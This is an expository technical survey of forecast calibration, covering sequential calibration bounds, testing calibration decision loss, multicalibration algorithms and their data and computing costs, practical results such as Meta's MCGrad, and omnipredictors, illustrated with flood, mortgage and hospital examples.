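Foster and Vohra's 1998 bound of $T^{2/3}$ on expected calibration error stood for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent in 2025 by an amount they did not calculate, and also proved the current lower bound. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, obtained the first explicit exponent, 0.66294. Their proof shows that a forecaster achieving it exists but does not give a fast way to compute its forecasts. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient method but also does not specify how much it lowers the exponent.

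These rates describe the very long run. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, $T^{0.6629}$ is about 9,500, and $\sqrt{T}\log T$ is almost 14,000. If the constants were equal, Hu and Wu's guarantee would become the better one only after tens of millions of rounds. *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (2025) achieves a swap regret of about $T^{1/3}$, which is better than $\sqrt{T}$, for some classes of loss and for the logarithmic score, which is unbounded and so outside Hu and Wu's result.

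*Smooth calibration error*, the last row of the table, addresses the problem that tiny changes to forecasts can greatly change the expected calibration error. If half of all days are wet, a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. But if a different tiny amount is added each day, no forecast value occurs twice, so each has an observed frequency of 0 or 1 and the expected calibration error jumps to about 0.5. Smooth calibration error weights the errors by a function that can change only gradually with the forecast, so errors at 0.50 and 0.51 can offset each other. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) settled its growth rate at $\sqrt{T}$. Fair coin tosses are not enough to prove this, because a forecaster can adjust later forecasts slightly to cancel earlier errors. The adversary in the proof therefore shifts the chance of the event as the forecaster's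 errors build up, so that any such correction is penalised.

### Many outcomes and many users

Calibrating the whole distribution takes too long when there are many possible outcomes. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves that the number of rounds required can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Using thresholds does not solve this problem, since Kleinberg and colleagues show that with four or more outcomes, no comparably simple family of decisions generates all the others.

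Noarov and colleagues (2023) take a different approach, and *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) builds on it. The forecaster works one round at a time and has to pass a test like the one behind decision calibration. On the days when a user takes a particular action, the average forecast must match the average outcome, so that she can't gain by swapping that action for another. Noarov and colleagues' method keeps the total error on any chosen set of forecasts to about the square root of the number of times the set comes up. Adding more sets raises this bound only slightly, because it grows with the logarithm of their number.

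A forecaster who doesn't know the users has to cover every set of forecasts that could lead some user to some action. For a yes-or-no event, these sets are intervals. A scale of 1,000 values has about 500,000 intervals, and the natural logarithm of 500,000 is only 13, so Roth and Shi achieve a swap regret of about $k\sqrt{T}$ for every user with $k$ actions. With three outcomes, the sets can be any convex shape. There are far more of these than intervals, and the bound worsens to about $kT^{5/8}$. With more than three outcomes, Roth and Shi get a rate of $T^{2/3}$, but only for users who respond smoothly instead of switching abruptly between actions.

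*Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the three-outcome bound to about $\sqrt{kT}$. The forecasts leading to one action form a polygon, because each comparison with another action adds at most one straight side. All of a user's polygons can be cut into a number of triangles proportional to $k$, so the forecaster needs to control the error only on triangles. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the resulting bound matches what a user could achieve by running her own learning algorithm with full knowledge of her payoffs. A second, much slower method extends the rate to any number of outcomes for users who best-respond exactly, if the forecaster knows the largest $k$.

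Hu and Wu's bound for yes-or-no events does not depend on the number of actions. Rivkin and colleagues argue that such a bound is probably impossible with more than two outcomes. They construct a user with at least on the order of $T$ actions whose swap regret is small only if the expected calibration error is also small. A bound that did not depend on the number of actions and grew at a fixed rate slower than $T$, regardless of the number of outcomes, would therefore be a breakthrough on the older problem of full calibration. This gives reason to doubt that such a bound exists but does not prove that it is impossible.

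### Why calibration decision loss is hard to test

An online forecaster can restrict itself to a limited set of values, but someone auditing an existing model cannot choose its forecasts, and a sample of them can greatly overstate calibration decision loss. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* gives an example in which forecasts are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No forecast appears twice in any sample, so with hindsight a user could replace each one with the outcome that followed and reduce her Brier score from at least 1/9 to zero. The loss measured on the sample is therefore large even though the true loss is zero, and collecting more data doesn't help. So no measure can both bound the regret of every user who best-responds exactly and give reliable results on samples.

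One solution is to allow fewer adjustments. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan and colleagues compare the user only with those who adjust the forecast by a rule from a stated family. They show that the amount of data needed depends on the family's *VC dimension*, here the largest number of forecasts that its rules, followed by a threshold, can divide into "act" and "don't act" in every possible way. Rules that always turn a higher forecast into a higher adjusted forecast have a low VC dimension, because they can only move the cut-off. Rules that change gradually can still move just above and below the threshold repeatedly, so they can produce any pattern of actions, and no finite sample is enough for them.

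Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, correcting a forecast with isotonic regression does about as well as the best increasing adjustment for every bounded proper scoring rule at once. This supports the common use of isotonic regression for recalibration.

Allowing only increasing adjustments can hide real losses, though. Suppose a model forecasts 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, but the event follows 60 percent of the 0.4 forecasts and 40 percent of the 0.6 forecasts. A user who predicts the event only when the forecast is 0.6 is right 40 percent of the time. Reversing her guesses would make her right 60 percent of the time. An increasing adjustment can't reverse them, so it can do no better than having her make the same guess every time, which is right 50 percent of the time. The restricted measure therefore counts only 10 percentage points of her 20-point regret.

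*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* keeps all the adjustments but changes how the user responds. She rounds the forecast at random to one of the two neighbouring points on a grid, then takes the action that would be best if the rounded forecast were correct. On a grid of eighths, 0.35 becomes 0.375 with probability 0.8 and 0.25 with probability 0.2, so the average is still 0.35. The measure, *soft-binned calibration decision loss*, chooses the grid so that the rounding error roughly equals the remaining decision loss. A user who rounds this way has a swap regret of at most four times the measure.

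| Measure | Adjustments covered | Typical error on $T$ calibrated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | All | Does not shrink |
| Cutoff calibration error | Increasing only | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | All | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Binned expected calibration error | All | $T^{-1/3}$ |
| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | All | $T^{-1/2}\log T$ |

The last three rows assume a user who responds to forecasts in a prescribed way, such as by rounding them first. In experiments, the soft-binned measure tracked swap regret even when the best adjustment was not an increasing function of the forecast, while *cutoff calibration error*, which measures total error over intervals of forecasts, no longer did.

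### Choosing a threshold for a known error

A user who can't recalibrate may still know roughly how large the errors are. She can then use the adjusted threshold from Rothblum and Yona's *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, introduced earlier. If every forecast may be off by up to $\alpha$, a threshold $t$ between $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha$ becomes $2t - \alpha$, and a lower one becomes 0, so she always acts. If she knows only that the expected calibration error is at most $\alpha$, a threshold below $\alpha$ becomes

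$$\max\!\Big(0,\; 1 + \alpha - \frac{\alpha}{t}\Big),$$

up to the spacing of the forecasts. Near 1 the rules are mirror images, and between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ she keeps her ordinary threshold.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a household that pays 0.95 to prevent damage of 10 would lower its threshold from 0.095 to 0.09 under the first rule and to about 0.05 under the second. The second rule is more cautious because the average error can be small even when a few errors are very large. If prevention cost 4, the household would not change its threshold under either rule.

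Rothblum and Yona tested the thresholds on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23 percent of whom died within six months. When the model was already well calibrated, the rule based on average error gave a small gain, while the one based on the largest error often did harm. The largest errors were at high predicted risks, where there were few patients, but the rule based on them also changed decisions at low risks, where the model was useful. Caution helped when the model had little training data, but with more data, assuming too large an error did more harm than good.

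They also trained a model without data on which patients had hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, before or on admission. Its calibration was much worse for these patients, and at some thresholds doctors would have done better to ignore the model. Adjusting the threshold for an average error of 0.2 almost eliminated this harm, but a hospital would have no reason to assume such a large error unless it had checked the model's calibration separately for these patients.

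## What does multicalibration add?

Multicalibration requires separate checks like the one the hospital needed for its patients with hypoxia. A forecast is *multicalibrated* for a collection of groups if it is calibrated within every one of them:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v,\; x \in G\,] = v \quad \text{for every group } G \text{ and every forecast value } v.$$

The groups may overlap. One patient can belong to the groups for women, people over 70, and women over 70 with hypoxia. If the only group is everyone, multicalibration is the same as ordinary calibration.

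### Fairness between groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to stop forecasters from neglecting part of a population. It describes a bank that predicts who will repay a mortgage. In one community most people are poor and unlikely to repay, so the bank's algorithm mainly distinguishes between applicants from elsewhere and gives everyone in the community the same low probability. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the forecast is calibrated for the community, but the bank still turns away every member who could have repaid.

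At the time, fairness researchers applied calibration to a few large groups, defined by attributes such as race or gender. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration for every sufficiently large group that a simple calculation on a person's record can identify, such as the people who share any given combination of four attributes. If one such combination identifies the community's creditworthy members, the forecasts for those members must also be right on average.

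The same paper defines a weaker condition, now called *multiaccuracy*, under which only the average forecast in each group has to match the frequency of the event:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p(x) \mid x \in G\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid x \in G\,] \quad \text{for every group } G.$$

The second river forecaster, who says 0.7 or 0.3, fails even this test on type A days, because the average forecast on those days is 0.6 but floods come on 90 percent of them. Adding 0.3 to the forecast on every type A day and subtracting 0.3 on every type B day makes the forecasts multiaccurate for both types and improves the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.12. But the forecasts are now 1 or 0.6 on type A days, when the true probability is 0.9, and 0.4 or 0 on type B days, when it is 0.1. The neighbour whose barrier costs 3 would raise it on the 100 type B days with a forecast of 0.4 to avoid an expected loss of only 1.

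In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) use an example with two people to show that the conditions differ. Each person has a probability of 0.5 of experiencing the event, but the forecaster predicts 0 for one and 1 for the other. The average forecast is correct even though each forecast is off by 0.5.

### Finding and correcting the errors

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can start from any forecast.

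1. Search all combinations of a group and a forecast value for one where the average outcome differs from the forecast by more than a tolerance $\alpha$, ignoring combinations with very few cases.
2. Add the difference to the forecast for the cases in that combination.
3. Repeat until no such combination is left.

The algorithm pools nearby forecasts into narrow bins to keep the number of combinations manageable. It has to repeat the search because groups overlap, so a correction that improves calibration for women may worsen it for people over 70.

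This could conceivably go on forever, with each correction undoing an earlier one. It doesn't, because every correction lowers the squared error. Suppose a combination contains a share $s$ of all cases, and the average outcome there exceeds the average forecast by $d$ (a negative number if the forecast is too high). Adding $d$ changes the average squared error among these cases by

$$\mathbb{E}[(p + d - y)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(p - y)^2] = d^2 - 2d\,\mathbb{E}[y - p] = -d^2,$$

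since $\mathbb{E}[y-p]$ is $d$. The Brier score over all cases therefore falls by $s\,d^2$. If a bin mixes slightly different forecasts, adding $d$ may push some of them below 0 or above 1. Moving those back to 0 or 1 brings them closer to the outcomes, so the score falls by at least $s\,d^2$ in any case.

The Brier score starts no higher than 1 and cannot go below 0, so if every correction is larger than $\alpha$ and affects at least a share $s$ of cases, there can be at most $1/(s\alpha^2)$ corrections. With a tolerance of 0.1 and combinations that hold at least 1 percent of cases, the limit is 10,000. If the first forecast is 0.5 for everyone, its Brier score is 0.25 and the limit is 2,500.

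The proof also shows that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, apart from sampling error. However, *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the corrected model is more complex than the original. According to *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), a working program has to save every correction in a list and apply them all, in order, to each new case.

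### The second forecaster, corrected

Suppose the groups are type A days and type B days. The second forecaster is calibrated overall, but the algorithm finds an error in all four combinations.

| Forecast | Type | Days | Floods | Corrected forecast | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A | 300 | 270 | 0.9 | 0.015 |
| 0.7 | B | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | A | 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
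| 0.3 | B | 300 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

The Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.09, a drop equal to the grouping loss of 0.12. The forecasts now match the third forecaster's, and the household's cost falls from 3.5 to 2.5 a day. Two groups, type A days and all days, would have been enough. Once the forecast for type A days has moved from 0.7 to 0.9, only type B days still have a forecast of 0.7, and the check on all days shows that floods follow just 10 percent of them.

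Now suppose the analyst doesn't know the type of day and has only the instrument that identifies it correctly three times in four. If the group is days with a reading of "type A", the algorithm doesn't change the second forecaster's forecasts, because they already use the instrument. They are 0.7 on every day with that reading and 0.3 on all other days. The same group would split the first forecaster's 0.5 into 0.7 and 0.3. Days with that reading flood far more often than others, but a group improves a forecast only if it is related to flooding among days with the same forecast.

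Adding a second instrument, equally reliable and with independent errors, gives a result between these cases. Floods come on 82 percent of days when both readings indicate type A, 18 percent when both indicate type B, and 50 percent when they disagree. The second instrument lowers the grouping loss from 0.12 to 0.096 and the household's cost from 3.5 to about 3.31. Some grouping loss remains because multicalibration removes only the part that comes from differences between its groups.

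Multicalibration can leave errors in small groups uncorrected, even when those groups are on the list. Dwork and colleagues construct an example with 100 forecast values, from 0.01 to 1, each given to 100 people. Of the people with a forecast of 0.3, 30 are certain to have the event and 70 are certain not to, and the other values follow the same pattern. For each value, one group on the list contains exactly the people with that forecast who are certain to have the event. Correcting for these groups would produce perfect forecasts. But each group is at most 1 percent of the population, so if errors are weighted by the share of the population affected, no group's error exceeds 0.0025, and a forecaster with a tolerance of 0.01 would correct nothing. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by measuring each error relative to the size of the set where it occurs, but their approach needs more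 data as the smallest group shrinks.

### GLAR, a correction in one pass

In their 2025 paper, Perez-Lebel and colleagues reuse the regions from their estimate of grouping loss, which subdivide each level set, to correct the forecasts. Their method, *grouping loss adaptative recalibration* or GLAR, replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its region:

$$p_{\text{GLAR}}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x),\, R(x)\,],$$

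where $R(x)$ is the region that contains $x$. The regions do not overlap, so one pass is enough. With a single region, GLAR is ordinary recalibration. With very small regions, the frequencies mostly reflect chance. In between, and if the frequencies are accurate, a user who trusts the new forecast does at least as well as with the recalibrated one, whatever her threshold.

On the hate-speech benchmark, GLAR took less computing than retraining the classifier's last layer or stacking a new model on top, but it also improved decisions less. GLAR is expected to gain less because it averages over each region and ignores differences inside it. An analyst who has already estimated the grouping regret needs no further estimates to apply the correction, since both use the same regions and frequencies.

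### How much data it takes

Suppose a forecaster wants the calibration error within every group to be at most $\varepsilon$, with each error weighted by the number of cases it affects. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Goal or method | Cases needed | With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | ten thousand |
| Multicalibration, best possible | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | a million |
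| Multicalibration, best fixed forecasts before 2026 | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | a trillion |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ | a hundred trillion |

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases are enough and, in general, necessary. Ordinary calibration needs few cases because a forecaster can estimate the long-run frequency and predict it every time. Some collections of groups rule this out. The proof constructs one in which the true probability rises in steps along a line, and any forecaster who is calibrated within all the groups has to locate the steps, which amounts to learning the true probability itself.

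If the list of groups stays the same while $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the number of cases needed still grows only as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, because the forecaster can report the observed frequency for each combination of memberships. But ten overlapping groups can form 1,024 combinations, so this soon becomes impractical as groups are added. The number of cases the general method needs depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm, which doubles between a thousand groups and a million. If each forecast consists of $k$ numbers instead of one, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) shows that about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ cases are enough.

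The first methods to reach $\varepsilon^{-3}$ randomised their forecasts. Two patients with identical records could therefore receive different risks, which makes a model hard to audit and act on. Drawing a forecast once for each input and reusing it can break calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common inputs, where the event never follows the first and always follows the second. The first input receives a forecast of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a forecast of 2/3 with probability 1/3. For the second input, these probabilities are reversed. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated if they are drawn afresh for every case, but if each input has a fixed forecast of 1/3 or 2/3, the expected calibration error is at least 1/6.

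The trouble comes from inputs that occur often, which are also the inputs with the most evidence in the record. Noarov and Roth's algorithm therefore calculates a range of plausible probabilities for each input, which narrows as the input appears more often, and keeps the random forecast close to that range. Fixing the coin tosses then does little harm, and the method produces ordinary, fixed forecasts at the optimal rate of $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

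### How much computing it takes

The original algorithm may have to check every group in each round, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. That number can be enormous if the collection includes every combination of four attributes, and it would be better to search directly for a group where calibration fails. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, the task of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance on noisy data whenever the collection contains a good one. Computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for rich collections in general.

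Good online learning methods do exist for many particular collections of tests. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, show how to convert any such method into a forecaster that makes predictions one at a time. The forecaster uses the learning method together with a standard solver, which picks each forecast. Its total multicalibration error is no larger than the learning method's regret.

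### Does it help in practice?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tables of personal data, images and text. To compare the corrected models fairly with uncorrected ones, they trained the uncorrected models on all the data, including the cases that the correction would have used. On the tabular data, the corrections did not improve simple neural networks' calibration for the worst-calibrated group. Isotonic regression, which does not use group membership, sometimes did nearly as well as the multicalibration algorithms. The algorithms helped models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, and some large image and language models, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

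The termination proof suggests why a well-trained model gains little from further correction. If the forecast were off by $d$ on a simple group with a share $s$ of the cases, correcting it would lower the squared error by $s\,d^2$. A network large enough to represent that correction, and trained until its error is nearly as low as possible, will already have made it. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* turns this idea into a theorem. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, point out that the theorem does not specify how large a network must be to be multicalibrated on a given set of groups.

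A year after Hansen and colleagues' study, engineers at Meta reported much better results. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction method that trains boosted decision trees on the inputs and the current forecast, adds their output to the forecast, and repeats. Because the trees can split on the forecast and the inputs together, they can find the kinds of cases where the forecast is off without anyone listing groups. The process stops when another round would not improve forecasts on held-out cases, so the original model stays unchanged if even the first round doesn't help.

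Meta tried MCGrad on 27 live models that already had Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method that fits an S-shaped curve. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them in randomised comparisons and replaced the old version. On another platform, it improved the logarithmic score for 88.7 percent of 120 models and the expected calibration error for 86 percent. The median improvement in the logarithmic score was small, at 1.4 percent.

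The 120 models had no recalibration before, so a simpler method might have achieved part of that gain. The comparison with Platt scaling is stronger evidence, because Platt scaling keeps cases in the same order and so cannot improve a measure that depends only on how well a model ranks them. With MCGrad, one such measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose on 24 of the 27 models, from 0.627 to 0.635 on one and from 0.530 to 0.657 on another. MCGrad must have used the inputs to correct the order of some cases that the old forecasts had ranked wrongly.

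Tax and colleagues present their results as contradicting those of Hansen and colleagues, but the two teams asked different questions. Hansen and colleagues asked whether someone training a new model should hold back data for a correction. Meta already had its models and wanted to know whether to add a correction to them.

The starting models and the amount of data also differed. In tests on 11 public datasets, MCGrad cut multicalibration error by an average of 56 percent, compared with 10 percent for isotonic regression and 1 percent for the original multicalibration algorithm. The forecasts it corrected came from logistic regression, a simple model that misses many patterns. Hansen and colleagues got their most negative result with neural networks, which miss fewer patterns. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also finds that corrections are especially useful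 for starting models with larger errors. Hansen and colleagues found that corrections work best with plenty of data. MCGrad's results fit that finding, with error falling by 93 percent on one dataset of 3.2 million records and by 3 percent on the smallest, which had 11,000.

Some of the gap between the algorithms comes from the choice of groups. The 56 percent figure is for a very large set of groups, generated by combining features. On the short lists of groups that Hansen and colleagues had used, the original algorithm cut the error by 36 percent and MCGrad cut it by 54 percent.

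Part of the difference comes from the algorithms' design. Older algorithms round the forecasts in every iteration and correct each bin separately, so every bin needs enough cases. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon report a common belief that a poorly chosen bin width does more harm with each iteration. MCGrad doesn't round between iterations. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that this kind of design produces a multicalibrated forecast after a single rounding at the end, as long as the trees can limit a correction to one group and one range of forecasts. But trees that flexible need more cases to train.

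MCGrad also closely resembles stacking, which brought the larger gains in Perez-Lebel and colleagues' benchmark. Meta's gains probably came less from calibration itself than from learning more from the inputs. Tax and colleagues warn that the check on held-out cases may not protect a model if the population later changes.

### Who chooses the groups?

An imperfect forecast cannot be calibrated for every possible group. Hansen and colleagues note that one can nearly always find a group on which an imperfect model fails, such as the cases it got wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exclude such groups because nobody could have identified them beforehand. In their example, a forecaster gives one city an 80 percent chance of rain and another a 20 percent chance on each of ten winter days. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that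 its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days, but no one could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

That still leaves many groups, and someone has to choose among them. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta struggled to name the groups that mattered and had no guidelines for doing so. MCGrad needs only a list of features, so its users don't have to define groups, but they still have to decide which features to list. A decision-maker and a regulator might choose differently. The household gains most from groups that separate days on either side of its threshold, while a regulator may care about a small minority whose forecasts hardly affect the average loss. Groups can also depend on how confident a human expert is about each case.

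The record limits all of these choices. If the bank knows only that an applicant belongs to the poor community, it cannot define a group that separates out the members who would repay, so multicalibration does not help them. Likewise, the hospital can correct its risk forecasts for patients with hypoxia only if someone records the hypoxia before the model makes its forecast. Multicalibration also does not correct for past unfairness that affects the recorded outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that members of a community may have low salaries because of past discrimination, and an accurate forecast of their repayment rates will reflect that.

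## Can one forecast serve every decision-maker?

Multicalibration began as a way to protect groups of people, but it also helps forecasters whose users have different loss functions. Developers usually train a model to minimise one loss function, and the model may discard information that a user with another loss function needs. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Omnipredictors* that one multicalibrated forecast can replace a family of models trained for different loss functions.

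### What training for one user throws away

In one example, the chance of an event is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are measurements between 0.1 and 1. A user with a decision threshold of 0.5 should act whenever $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, so a linear model trained for her might score each case by $x_1 - x_2$. Someone with a threshold of 0.2 should act whenever $4x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, but he can't determine this from her score. Measurements of 0.1 and 0.6 give a score of −0.5 and a true probability of 0.14, while measurements of 0.5 and 1 give the same score but a true probability of 0.33, so he should act only in the second case. Recalibration doesn't help, because it gives cases with the same score the same forecast.

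In another blog post from 2024, Jessica Hullman imagines two equally well calibrated models of a state with two parts. Each model predicts one part perfectly and gives no information about the other, so which model is better depends on which part matters for the decision.

Something similar can happen with a single event. On another river, a storm occurs upstream on one day in five. The reservoir above the town is also empty, and so able to absorb water, on one day in five, independently of the storms.

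| Storm | Reservoir empty | Days in 100 | Chance of flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64 | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | 16 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 16 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 0.5 |

A forecaster who knows only about storms gives 0.9 on storm days and 0.4 on the rest. One who knows only about the reservoir gives 0.1 when it is empty and 0.6 otherwise. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both have a Brier score of 0.21. A flood does damage of 10 to a farm and to a mill, but the farm can protect itself for 3 a day and the mill has to pay 7. Their average daily costs are:

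| Forecast based on | Farm | Mill |
|---|---|---|
| Storms | 3 | 4.6 |
| Reservoir | 2.6 | 5 |
| Both | 2.52 | 4.52 |

The farm needs to know when it can safely leave its barrier down, which it can do when the reservoir is empty. The mill needs a strong reason to pay for protection, such as a storm. A model limited to one feature and trained on the farm's losses would use the state of the reservoir. That model would be worthless to the mill, which would still pay 5 a day, the same as with no forecast.

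### What an omnipredictor promises

An *omnipredictor* is a forecast that does as well for each user as a rule chosen specially for her. The definition depends on a class $\mathcal{L}$ of loss functions and a class $\mathcal{C}$ of comparison rules, each of which turns inputs into actions. The forecast $p$ is an omnipredictor with error $\varepsilon$ if every loss $\ell$ in $\mathcal{L}$ has an adjustment $k_\ell$ such that

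$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)), y)] \;\le\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(c(x), y)] + \varepsilon.$$

The adjustment is normally just the best response, which a user can work out from her own losses without any more data.

If the comparison rules use only one feature, an omnipredictor with no error can cost the farm at most 2.6 and the mill at most 4.6. The forecast based on both features stays within both limits, but neither one-feature forecast does.

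Calibration alone gives a weaker guarantee than omniprediction. It ensures only that a user who trusts the forecast does at least as well as with any rule of the form $\sigma(p(x))$, which depends only on the forecast. With an omnipredictor, the user must also do at least as well as with rules of the form $c(x)$, which use the inputs directly. A farm that trusts the storm forecaster pays 3 a day, and no other way of using the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.4 would cost less, but the rule "protect unless the reservoir is empty" costs 2.6.

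The true probability is an omnipredictor for every class of losses and rules, but it is usually too hard to learn. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, show that competing with every possible rule amounts to learning the true probability. If a forecast is off by $d$ on average, its largest regret across all proper scoring rules with penalties between 0 and 1 is between $d^2/210$ and $2d$. With ten inputs, halving $d$ can take about 4,000 times as many cases if the only assumption is a limit on how fast the true probability changes with the inputs. Restricting which rules the forecast must compete with makes the problem manageable.

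### Why multicalibration is enough

The proof in *Omnipredictors* covers losses that are *convex* in the action, meaning that averaging two actions never gives a loss greater than the average of their losses. Actions have to be numbers, so suppose the farm can protect any share $a$ of its property. Its loss is then $3a + 10(1-a)y$, which is linear in $a$ and therefore convex.

Multicalibration also has to apply to rules that output numbers. For each rule $c$ and each forecast value $v$, the forecast must satisfy

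$$\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,(y - v) \mid p(x) = v\,] = 0.$$

If $c$ outputs only 0 or 1, the equation is the ordinary condition for the group of cases where $c$ outputs 1. For a calibrated forecast, the equation means that $c(x)$ and the outcome are uncorrelated within the level set, so the rule's average action there is $\bar c$ both when the event happens and when it does not.

Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be those two averages before assuming that they are equal. The rule's average loss in the level set is

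$$\begin{aligned}
& v\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(c(x),1) \mid y=1] + (1-v)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(c(x),0) \mid y=0] \\
&\quad\ge\; v\,\ell(c_1,1) + (1-v)\,\ell(c_0,0) && \text{(convexity)} \\
&\quad=\; v\,\ell(\bar c,1) + (1-v)\,\ell(\bar c,0) && \text{(multicalibration)} \\
&\quad\ge\; v\,\ell(a^*(v),1) + (1-v)\,\ell(a^*(v),0) && \text{(best response)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the average loss of a user who trusts the forecast. So within a level set, the rival gains nothing by varying its action from case to case. It would do no worse by always taking its average action, and the best response is at least as good.

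The storm forecaster fails at the second step. On days with a forecast of 0.4, the rule "protect unless the reservoir is empty" protects the farm every time there is a flood but on only two thirds of the dry days. Replacing the rule with its average action would discard useful information.

In practice the correlation is never exactly zero. If its size, measured as a covariance and averaged over level sets, is at most $\alpha$, and changing the action by 1 changes the loss by at most $B$, then the omniprediction error is at most $2\alpha B$. For the farm, $B$ is 7, so an $\alpha$ of 0.01 adds at most 0.14 to its daily loss.

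The guarantee extends to weighted sums of the comparison rules, with an error that grows with the total weight. The forecast may also do much better than the guarantee requires. *Omnipredictors* gives an example with two yes-or-no features and four equally common inputs, whose true probabilities can be 0, 0.02, 0.02 and 1. Predictions from any multicalibrated forecast are wrong 1 percent of the time, while the best weighted sum of the features has an average error of 25 percent.

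Convexity is essential, though. When three fair coins are tossed, no single coin is correlated with whether the number of heads is even, so a constant forecast of 0.5 for that event is perfectly multicalibrated for all weighted sums of the coins. A user who guesses from that forecast is right half of the time, while someone who predicts "even" whenever there are at least two heads, and "odd" otherwise, is right three quarters of the time. The proof does not cover this second rule, which applies a sharp cut-off to a weighted sum. The forecaster can fix this by adding "at least two heads" to the list of groups, since the forecast of 0.5 is wrong for that group.

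### A cheaper route

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a proof that needs less than multicalibration. It imagines a simulated world with the same inputs, where a coin weighted by the forecast decides each outcome. The forecast is the true probability in that world, so a user who trusts it does at least as well as any rival. The same is true in the real world if two average losses are the same in both worlds:

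$$\text{user, real} \;=\; \text{user, simulated} \;\le\; \text{rival, simulated} \;=\; \text{rival, real}.$$

Calibration gives the first equality, because it lets users predict their own average loss. The last one concerns the rival. If $\tilde y$ is the simulated outcome, the rival's loss differs between the worlds by

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(c(x),y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(c(x),\tilde y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\ell(c(x),1) - \ell(c(x),0)\big)\,(y - p(x))\big].$$

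Multiaccuracy makes this zero if it covers the function in the inner brackets. For the farm, that function is 0 when the rival protects and 10 when it does not. So the forecasts only have to be right on average over all the days when the rival leaves its barrier down, not separately for each forecast value.

The storm forecaster fails this check too. On days when the reservoir is empty, the average forecast is 0.5, but floods occur on only 10 percent of those days. In the simulated world, the rule "protect unless the reservoir is empty" costs the farm 3.4 a day, more than the 3 it pays by trusting the forecast, but in the real world the rule costs only 2.6.

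If the comparison rules give only yes-or-no answers, calibration plus multiaccuracy for those rules is enough for every loss function, convex or not. If the rules output numbers, it is also enough for the losses behind linear and logistic regression. For convex losses in general, multicalibration for the rules is enough, but the approach based on calibration and multiaccuracy requires multiaccuracy for a richer set of functions than the rules themselves.

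The cheaper route also gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose that two forecasts are equally common in winter and summer, and floods follow them at these rates:

| Forecast | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 30% |

The forecasts are calibrated overall and correct on average in each season. If a household can pay 5 to prevent damage of 10, trusting the forecasts costs it an average of 4.5 a day, while the best rule based on season alone costs 5. But using both the season and the forecast would cut the cost to 3.5, with the household protecting on summer days when the forecast is 0.4 and on winter days when it is 0.6.

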